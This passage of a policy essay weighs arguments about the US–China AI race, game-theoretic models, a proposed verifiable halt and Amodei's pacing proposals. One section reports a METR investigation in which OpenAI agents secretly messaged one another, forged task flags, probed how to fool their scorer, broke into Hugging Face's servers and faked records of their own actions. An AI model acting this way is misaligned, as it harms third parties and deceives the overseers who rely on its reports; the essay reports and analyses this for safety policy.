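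Bessent's September remark makes the strong claim, but his other statements mostly fit the weaker one. International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reports that he said "We cannot lose our lead" on 2 October and gave as his reason that America would lose leverage in negotiations with China. In May he had similarly doubted that the two countries would be discussing AI at all if China were in front, as The Daily Signal reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If losing the lead meant falling permanently under China's control, the loss of negotiating leverage would be a minor concern.

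House Speaker Mike Johnson's position is also ambiguous. On 13 September he told CNN that Congress should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium", though he accepted on NBC that AI needed some guardrails (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Two days later he said that a moratorium would cost America its edge over China and threaten national security (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*), but someone could say the same about a moratorium on any important military technology.

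Both men also said AI companies should slow down voluntarily if they are worried. This is hard to reconcile with believing the race is decisive, because a delay helps China just as much whether American companies choose it or a law requires it. Johnson and Bessent might answer that a company can speed up again the next day, whereas Congress might take months to lift a moratorium. They may also doubt that the companies would slow down. Still, an official who thought every month counted would presumably ask the companies not to slow down.

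By November, Bessent was defending cooperation alongside competition. On the 10th he promoted the new dialogue with Beijing but said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Ten days later, after the two presidents met in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Someone who believes in a decisive race could accept all of this, since none of it slows either country's AI development.

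### What the argument implies for policy

If the race is decisive, the size of the leader's lead over its nearest rival matters most. A country can widen its lead by moving faster or by holding the rival back, and Aschenbrenner wants America to do both. To move faster, America would build large computing clusters, and the power stations to run them, at home rather than in dictatorships that offer easy money. To hold China back, it would restrict chip exports and protect AI companies' secrets much more strictly. He also wants the companies to work with the armed forces and intelligence agencies, because a better model only helps in a war if the military can use it.

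Building faster brings superintelligence closer and leaves less time to learn how to control it. Export controls and better security can lengthen the lead without shortening that time, although secrecy makes it harder for outside scientists to check a company's safety work. So someone could accept Aschenbrenner's whole account of the race and still prefer to put most of the effort into holding China back.

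The weaker claim can lead to nearly opposite policies. A government that mainly wants a commercial edge might sell advanced chips to China, both for the money and to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Asked about the approvals in May, Bessent said he knew nothing about them and that such decisions belonged to the Commerce Department, The Daily Signal reported. The sales make some sense in a long commercial rivalry, but very little if the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the other.

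The weaker claim also gives less reason to oppose a pause. A country that stopped for six months would lose some sales and military advantage, and it could weigh those losses against the safety gained, as governments do when they delay a new aircraft or drug. Only a decisive race makes the possible loss so large that almost no gain in safety could outweigh it.

### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner expects the intelligence explosion to raise new and difficult problems in controlling AI, and thinks developers may have to slow down during it. In Situational Awareness, he suggests that they might wait six months to be surer that their systems are safe, or move much of their computing power from improving AI to making it safe. They can do this only if they are well ahead. He calls this "cashing in" part of the lead, and it is his main answer to people who say that racing is reckless.

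A country with a two-year lead could wait six months and still be 18 months ahead, but Aschenbrenner thinks a country with a two-month lead would almost certainly not wait, because it would end up four months behind. Curtis reports in *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* that Bessent put the American lead at only three to six months in April 2026. A six-month delay would use up all of that or more. If Bessent's estimate is right, the United States would have to lengthen its lead a great deal to have the kind that Aschenbrenner's answer depends on.

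One can reasonably argue for saving the delay until late, because researchers could then study systems close to the dangerous ones, with help from automated researchers, and might learn more in six months than they could in several years now. In the formula for the gain from slowing, c would be higher. But r might be higher too, because on Aschenbrenner's account a rival could gain the most ground in those months. Developers would also have to recognise the right moment to stop while their systems were improving faster than ever.

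Someone would then have to make the decision. America's leading AI companies compete with one another as well as with China, and a company might be two years ahead of every Chinese laboratory but only a few weeks ahead of another American one. Unless the government could make them all wait, the national lead wouldn't give any of them much time. The government would also need a good estimate of China's progress while both countries were keeping their work secret, and it might assume the worst.

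The original Manhattan Project isn't an encouraging precedent. The Allies began it largely because they feared Germany would build the bomb first. By the end of 1944 they had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the work continued at full speed, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left the project on grounds of conscience. The comparison with AI is imperfect, since the war with Japan was still going on and few of the scientists thought the bomb might escape their control.

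A leader that slowed down would also give its rivals more time to react. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that rivals would be strongly tempted to disable the leader's computing clusters before it pulled irreversibly ahead, and critics of racing think this problem defeats the whole argument.

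## The case that a decisive race ends badly even for the winner

In December 2024 Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman published *The Manhattan Trap*, largely in answer to Aschenbrenner and to Amodei's early call for military superiority. Like the advocates of racing, they assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. They argue that rivals would have reason to strike before the system was ready, that a system so powerful would be unusually hard to control, and that the few people in command of it could take over their own country.

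The argument does not apply to officials who only want a general lead in technology. Katzke and Futerman say a country can pursue that lead without racing to superintelligence.

### Why a rival might strike first

If an American superintelligence could disarm China, the Chinese government would have a motive to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project succeeded. The attack could be small, using hackers or conventional missiles, and Beijing might bet that Washington wouldn't start a nuclear war over it. Katzke and Futerman point out that American advocates have given rivals plenty of reason to worry. Amodei, for instance, wrote of an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

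They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war, and they think all three fail. China might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then America would have nobody to race against. America might hide its progress, but the project would need vast amounts of electricity, chips and staff, which are hard to conceal, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or China might think it could win, but then the race would be very close, leaving America no lead to use for safety work. Better security doesn't solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the work, China keeps up, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

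A supporter of racing can reply that a motive to attack is not enough to make an attack likely. Chinese leaders would have to risk a nuclear war on a forecast about software, know roughly how close the Americans were, and expect the damage to set the American programme back by years. American officials discussed preventive attacks on the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes but never carried them out. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons.

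*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash) examines what would make a preventive attack more likely. The newsletter Import AI summarizes the paper's answer to whether the race makes war more likely as yes, "if people believe in powerful AI". If that is right, the danger depends partly on what governments say, and officials who announce that the winner will rule the world increase it. Rivals might also threaten sabotage to deter each other from trying to win, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose, but if the threat worked, it would stop the race as well as the war.

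The racer's best way to avoid this problem is probably surprise. If AI improves from roughly human level to superintelligence in a few weeks, China may not realise in time that it has to act. But a jump that fast makes the next problem worse.

### Why a decisive jump is hard to control

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that losing control of a superintelligence is a greater risk if the race is decisive, though it takes no position on how likely people are to lose control in general. The harm would be greater because a system that can overpower every army on Earth can also overpower the country that built it. Loss of control would also be more likely. To be decisive, the system would have to beat every other advanced AI as well as today's armies, which suggests a very rapid jump in ability. Safety methods that worked before the jump might fail after it, and researchers would have little time to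 find new ones. Competition would make this worse by drawing people and computing power away from safety research.

The point about harm is strong, but the point about likelihood is more open to dispute. A leader could also pull ahead slowly, by a few per cent a month for years, and test its systems along the way. Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely to end in dominance, because the losing side would see it coming and could steal the technology or attack, and because gradual advances tend to spread across borders. Their reply is reasonable, but it depends on how well export controls and secrecy work. A supporter of racing could also argue that a fast jump helps the leader, who could stop partway with an AI strong enough to win but not too strong to control. Nobody knows whether such a point exists, or whether anyone would recognise it when they reached it.

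### Who would command the winner's AI

Even if America avoids a war and keeps control of its superintelligence, somebody has to give the orders, whether a company's chief executive, the head of a government project or a few security officials. An AI that gave America a decisive advantage over China would also give those people one over Congress, the courts and the army. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup much easier and leave democracy dependent on the goodwill of whoever was in charge.

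They suggest that a superintelligence might have to refuse some orders, as soldiers should refuse illegal ones. Someone would have to write the rules for which orders it refuses, and those rules would amount to a constitution. A race leaves little time to write them and creates a strong reason to do it in secret.

Racers can point out that America remained a democracy from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. But nuclear weapons are little use for watching citizens or arresting opponents, and a superintelligence could do both. Racers can argue more convincingly that institutions could guard against abuse. For example, several branches of government could each hold part of the authority over the system, and judges could have their own AI to inspect it. None of these safeguards exist yet, but a government could start building them now without slowing research. A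 racer might also accept some risk of American oligarchy if the alternative is Chinese rule.

These dangers come one after another, so the chances of avoiding each one multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that America had a 90% chance of avoiding war, then an 80% chance of keeping control, then an 80% chance of staying democratic. Its chance of getting through all three would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58%, even though each chance looks fairly good on its own. Whether racing is worth that risk depends on what happens if America holds back.

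### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

Katzke and Futerman say the AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will race. Many people who favour racing agree that everyone would be better off if nobody raced, but they think the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A promise to stop is worthless in a prisoner's dilemma unless someone can enforce it, but in a trust dilemma it may be enough for each side to see that the other has stopped.

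The payoffs printed in *The Manhattan Trap* don't quite show this. Each country gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, one country gets 2 and the other gets 0. By the usual convention, where the first number belongs to the player choosing the row, the country that cooperates alone gets the 2. Cooperating would then be better whatever the other side did, so there would be no dilemma. The table matches the text only if the lone defector gets the 2. In that case, a country should cooperate if it thinks the chance that the other will is above 1/9. That threshold is very low, and it depends on payoffs chosen for illustration.

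A less generous example shows what the disagreement depends on. These are one country's payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4q on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2. Holding back is better when 4q is more than q + 2, which means q must be above 2/3. If racing while the rival holds back were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be worth 3q + 2 on average. That is more than 4q for any q, so the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

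War, loss of control and tyranny at home are all reasons to think that winning alone is no better than nobody racing. Someone who expects America to get past all three, and who thinks an agreement would leave a hostile China in place, might well still prefer winning.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that the necessary level of trust falls as the gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race widens. That is only partly true. In the example, if a mutual race is worth 1 instead of 2, the threshold drops from 2/3 to 1/2. But if mutual restraint rises to 6 and racing alone rises to 5, the gap doubles and the threshold stays at 2/3, because racing alone has gained as much value as mutual restraint.

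Other researchers have modelled the same choice and disagree about which game it is. Abraham, Kavner and Moon call it a prisoner's dilemma in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which America and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the option of striking first makes things worse. Cooperation starts to look possible only when he adds dangers that build up for both sides, such as misaligned AI.

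Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show how one game can turn into the other. In their model, a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins everyone, while one that pauses takes no such risk. They give a safe win a value of 1 and then ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be for countries to pause. For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, their formulas give the following results:

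- If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both countries race.
- If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each country pauses even if the other races.
- In between, they face a trust dilemma.

If a safe loser would still get 30% of the winner's benefits, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the gap between the countries is large, the leader may instead be comfortable enough to pause while the country behind races to overtake it.

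In the model, though, a country that pauses can still win. In the low-uncertainty case, it has an 18% chance against an equally capable rival that races. "Pausing" is therefore closer to careful development than to a halt, so the results don't transfer neatly to a treaty that forbids superintelligence altogether.

### How competition wears down safety

A much older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), supports the claim that racers cut corners. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

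Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its *enmity*, which measures how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, and when μ is small, a team can gain a lot by taking risks.

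Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s times the enmity, e. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, in which case it has added risk for no gain. These effects balance at s = μ/(en), and if that is more than 1, teams choose full safety. More teams, more enmity and a bigger reward for risk-taking all reduce safety.

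Knowledge changes the result in a way Armstrong and colleagues didn't expect. These are the chances of disaster their formulas give when enmity is 1 and μ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

In the model, teams that know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, are the most careful. A team that knows only its own skill takes risks if it is weak. When everyone's skill is public, the most skilled team always wins, but it can be only as safe as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3. This is the same idea as Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a lead for safety.

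Extra teams sometimes lower the risk. When each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal, the winner of a larger field is less likely to be a weak team taking desperate risks. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

The percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes that a team with no precautions always causes a disaster and a fully careful team never does, and nobody knows what μ is for AI. The model also gives racers some reassurance, since two teams that know nothing are perfectly safe once μ reaches 2. Inspectors can check whether a country is training a forbidden model without revealing how good its researchers are, so letting countries see more of each other's work, as *The Manhattan Trap* recommends, need not conflict with the model, though it seems to. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that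 secrecy can get in the way of agreements.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) points to the same pressure on whoever is losing. It uses a game in which two companies choose each round between safe and unsafe development. Under the rules described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an unsafe choice moves a company forward 1.5 steps instead of 1, but adds to the chance that it loses everything if it wins. Two companies that always play safe can expect 59 points each. Two that always play unsafe can expect 68 points each before accounting for the risk of disaster, so they do worse than the safe pair once that risk passes about 13%. But a company that finishes behind keeps its earnings however recklessly it played. In a real loss of control, the losers would suffer too, which might make them more careful than players in this game.

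### What happened in 43 simulated races

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about the race to very advanced AI. Players usually form four teams, which represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. On each turn, a team picks up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to fund, and it can keep these choices secret. Teams build up military, cyber and diplomatic power as well as research capacity. When a team deploys the most advanced AI, it rolls dice to determine whether the system is safe, and earlier safety research improves the odds.

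Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Companies nearly always ended up racing one another when their research was public. They told governments that safety was important but often neglected it themselves. Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked to stop the leader, using cyber operations or military force.

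In almost every game, facilitators offered teams the chance to delay deploying their most advanced AI. No team ever did so because of immediate safety concerns, even though many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to. In a few games, players agreed to slow down or to develop the AI jointly, but someone usually broke the agreement. Still, games in which players paused before reaching human-level AI often turned out better. The facilitators came to think that a good outcome usually needed a promise that the winner would leave other countries' governments alone, since losers otherwise felt they had to fight.

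These games, which *The Manhattan Trap* cites, are weak evidence that runners-up attack. The three facilitators designed the game, judged the players' moves, and then wrote about the patterns they remembered, with written reports for only 17 of the 43 games. They wanted players to learn about catastrophic risks, so they built a game that resembles a race and made AI improve faster than they expected it to in reality. Most players were educated, fairly wealthy people from Europe and North America, including those playing China's leaders. The players also knew that the outcome would have no real consequences for them, and a team on its last turn has little reason to wait.

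The games do show that people who understand the danger can still persuade themselves to take the risk. They also don't fit a trust dilemma well, because if both sides preferred mutual restraint, agreements should have held more often. Perhaps the players couldn't check well enough what others were doing, or perhaps they just wanted to win.

### If it doesn't matter who wins

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further than Katzke and Futerman in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the book's website, argues against rushing because developers can't yet make an AI want what they intend. Learning how would normally take a lot of trial and error, and people might not survive the first serious error. The page points out that the Chernobyl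 reactor exploded even though scientists understood it and its operators had a safety manual, while AI developers have no comparable understanding or manual. It concludes that it makes no difference whether good or bad people build the system, because an AI doesn't pick up its values from "whoever's standing closest".

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers, made a milder version of this argument in Time in 2023. She argued that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of this one may be the AI. She compares it to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks he can do it more safely than a rival would.

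If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the trust dilemma disappears, because holding back would never be worse than racing, however little one side trusted the other. In the earlier example, racing alone, racing together and holding back alone would all be worth 0, since each ends with somebody building a superintelligence. Only mutual restraint would be worth more than 0.

Most experts are much less certain of disaster. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, say that many put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. At that level, who wins matters a great deal, as an example in *The Manhattan Trap* shows. Suppose America has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds it, which America considers as bad as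 losing control itself. A government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead, since that is the smaller risk. If a treaty could cut China's chance of building it to 5%, the same government would hold back. If it agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that it was nearly certain to lose control, it would hold back even without a treaty.

### A halt that countries could check

Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, have drafted the kind of agreement that Yudkowsky and Soares want. America and China would lead it and try to bring in every other country. The agreement would ban any new training run that used more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and anyone could carry out smaller ones. People could go on using existing models. The limit is low enough that it would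 have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips and track new ones as they left the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If a country broke the rules or stayed outside the agreement and tried to build a superintelligence, the others would first try diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt its work.

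The agreement would also ban some research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a run at the legal limit could match one that takes 81 times as much computing today. Eventually home computers might be powerful enough to be dangerous. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also warns that if countries controlled only chips, progress would continue through data and algorithms, but it leaves open which research to restrict. Under the agreement, inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

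The halt might last for decades. It would end when researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years and broadly agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence. The authors accept that the world would miss out on useful AI in the meantime, that America would give up its lead, and that some governments might misuse the monitoring. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, from the same institute, rates the risks of four paths. It rates a halt as low risk for loss of control, misuse and war but medium risk for a bad lock-in, and an American national project as high risk for everything except misuse.

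Katzke and Futerman expect a treaty to need far less policing, partly because neither side will look for ways to cheat if both really prefer restraint. They say arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also expose other military secrets. It works best when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and isn't integrated into the economy. They think AI in general meets neither condition but that a superintelligence project would meet both, since it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see.

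The draft agreement suggests Katzke and Futerman are too optimistic. Its limit covers ordinary commercial models, because nobody can predict which training run will produce something dangerous. Companies also use the same chips to serve customers and to train the next model. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would get harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

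### Stopping together and stopping alone

A common objection to a long halt is that a short pause near the end might be enough, since AI systems could by then do much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues admit that this might work if developers had a detailed plan and were far more cautious than they are now, but they call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. Any AI capable enough to solve the safety problem may already be too dangerous to trust. That is a good reason to doubt the plan, but it doesn't show that the plan would fail. There could be a range of capability in which AI systems speed up safety research and people can still check the results.

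Waiting to see is also risky. Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research, because after that governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. OpenAI now has its automated research intern, so there may be little time left to do this.

The most influential objection to a pause in Washington is that China wouldn't stop. After tens of thousands of people signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that a ban in one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues report. Scher and colleagues largely agree. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if America paused alone, and that the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up if only America and China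 paused.

Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view loses almost nothing by stopping alone, but gains only those six months. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could lose a great deal by stopping alone. Both have reason to prefer offering to stop if others do, as long as everyone can verify compliance. Such an offer would also test whether the race is a trust dilemma, since a government that could see its rival had stopped and still refused to stop would presumably want to win.

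Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither America nor China was worried enough in 2025 to accept their agreement, so they propose starting with smaller steps such as sharing information. Their institute also wants governments to set up the laws, inspectors and chip tracking needed for a halt, which it calls an "off switch", before anyone decides to use it. A government that expects to keep control of its AI could still want that option, but it would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres years before knowing whether it would ever agree to stop.

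## The case for slowing the frontier while keeping a lead

In January 2026, Dario Amodei thought that slowing AI was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. By September he was asking every frontier company to slow down. He still rejects the kind of halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want, but hopes to get much of its benefit while giving up less. For that to work, people have to learn something useful in the extra time, and the United States has to take the time without losing its lead. In the formula for the gain from slowing, c must be large and r must stay small.

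In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it now helps to build its successors, and he fears that its progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

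In early July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and bring back a "flag", data that proves the break-in worked. Some tasks were impossible because the specified weakness didn't let anyone in. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they noticed that they shared a store of software packages and began leaving messages for one another by creating folders in it. About 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

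Within hours the agents had worked out how to forge the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. So they tried to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the rest. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the group hoped that records stored on Hugging Face would give clues about the scorer. By the next afternoon agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 took part. Of the 533 that had already been on the message board for at least four hours, over 90% joined in quickly.

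OpenAI's version of the test never checked the transcripts, so a forged flag would have passed. The agents attacked another company to get around a safeguard that didn't exist.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they tended to help their peers. About 7% of the transcripts also contained faked records of the agents' own actions, which is worrying because people rely on such records to supervise AI. The fakes METR found were small tests, though, and in the cases it saw, the agents meant to fool the automated scorer, not a human reader. The agents never found the general method of cheating they were looking for. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

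Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The July transcripts can't confirm this forecast, which goes beyond the investigation to what stronger models could do if they were equally misaligned. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

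### Why 2026 and not 2023

Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the time. Models then couldn't act coherently on their own or do much deceiving or hacking. Studying them to learn how a dangerous AI might misbehave would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models do deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now observe these failures, trace them to the training that produced them and test remedies. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on alignment.

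This fits Fisher's point that waiting is valuable only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. The Hugging Face transcripts are a good example of what there is to learn. They show hundreds of agents reasoning in writing about whether to join an attack, which no model from 2023 could have produced.

But extra time is useful for more than alignment research. During a delay in 2023, governments could have set up inspections and trained inspectors, and companies could have worked on protecting their models from theft. Amodei says that society needs time to debate how to use AI, which was also true in 2023. His argument shows more convincingly that a slowdown is worth more now than that it was worth little in 2023.

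Lessons from today's models may also not apply to much stronger ones. If the sudden jump that Katzke and Futerman worry about happens, a remedy that works on GPT-6 might fail on a superintelligence. Pacing partly addresses this problem. If each generation is only a little more capable than the last, and researchers have time to study it before the next, a method that stops working is more likely to fail while people can still fix it.

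Amodei wasn't the only person at a leading company to reach this conclusion. In *Pacing consensus*, a post published six days before Amodei's essay, Sloan (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as believing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

### From three steps to five principles

The September essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so they could check its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Amodei expects some of this to be legally difficult without government help, presumably because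 competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing. He doesn't insist on this order.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei turned from what companies should promise to what the law should require. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out his five principles:

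1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public were unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
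4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

For the fourth principle, Amodei suggests a waiting period before a significantly more capable model may help to improve future models. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training each one. If a new generation takes six months, a two-week wait lengthens the cycle by only about 8%. But if AI could produce a new generation in a week, the same wait would triple the time, and however fast AI became, a company could not go through more than about 26 generations in a year. The rule therefore does little until progress becomes extremely fast, which is when Amodei thinks people would most need it. It is unclear whether anyone could learn enough in 14 days to justify continuing.

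Anthropic also put off training its next model from November to January to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

Amodei still opposes halting every company in advance, whatever the tests show, although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Pacing and pausing are closer than this suggests, because a government that can forbid a training run under the second principle can stop a company's frontier work altogether. If every company failed the tests, the result would be a pause.

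### Whether the United States can afford it

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), from the research organisation Forethought, makes the most detailed case that slowing down would not give China the lead. It takes the safety case for pacing as given. Its example of pacing is a cap on the computing power that companies use for frontier research, while they keep deploying AI.

One argument for slowing down is that haste causes setbacks of its own. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. A lead is also of little use if China can steal the models behind it. Frontier companies are not on course to protect their models from state spies, and slower development would give them time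 to improve their security.

These points show that a little caution may have no downside. A slowdown of a year or two needs a stronger argument, and Parrack bases one on the American lead in computing power. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American company may have about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally capable. The speed advantage is smaller than the computing advantage because some research has to be done in sequence.

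The two figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing power. If that relationship holds at other levels, it gives a rough idea of what the American company could buy by slowing down:

| Research computing power, compared with the Chinese company | Research speed, compared with the Chinese company | Time to make what is now a year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times (full speed) | 1.9 times | 12 months |
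| 2 times | 1.4 times | 16 months |
| Equal | Equal | 23 months |

With twice the Chinese company's research computing power, the American company would still extend its lead, but it would gain only four extra months for each year of progress. With equal computing power, its lead would stop growing, but it would gain about eleven months, close to the lower end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants.

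A more specific plan runs into the same limit. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their chips, subject to an independent audit, and then cap the share used for research that makes models more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to put a more durable policy in place. But a cap strict enough to gain that year could eliminate the American advantage in speed. In their example, a company starts out using 64% of its computing power for this research. If an American company with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese rival cut its share from 64% to 15% while the rival stayed at 64%, it would have only about 0.8 times as much computing power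 for research as the rival.

Parrack's second argument would hold even if the two countries' models were equally good. With nine times the computing power, America could run about nine times as many AI workers, in companies or in the armed forces. If China put half of its computing power into research and America matched that amount, America would have 17 times as much left for deployment (8.5 units against 0.5, counting China's total as one unit). It could then set several AI defenders against every attacker. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had made a similar point the year before, describing AI systems as virtual employees whose number depends on the supply of chips.

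A ninefold advantage in deployment is reassuring if the contest depends on quantity. It shouldn't give much comfort to someone who is sure that the race is decisive in Aschenbrenner's sense, because he expects a somewhat better model to be able to defeat any number of weaker ones during an intelligence explosion.

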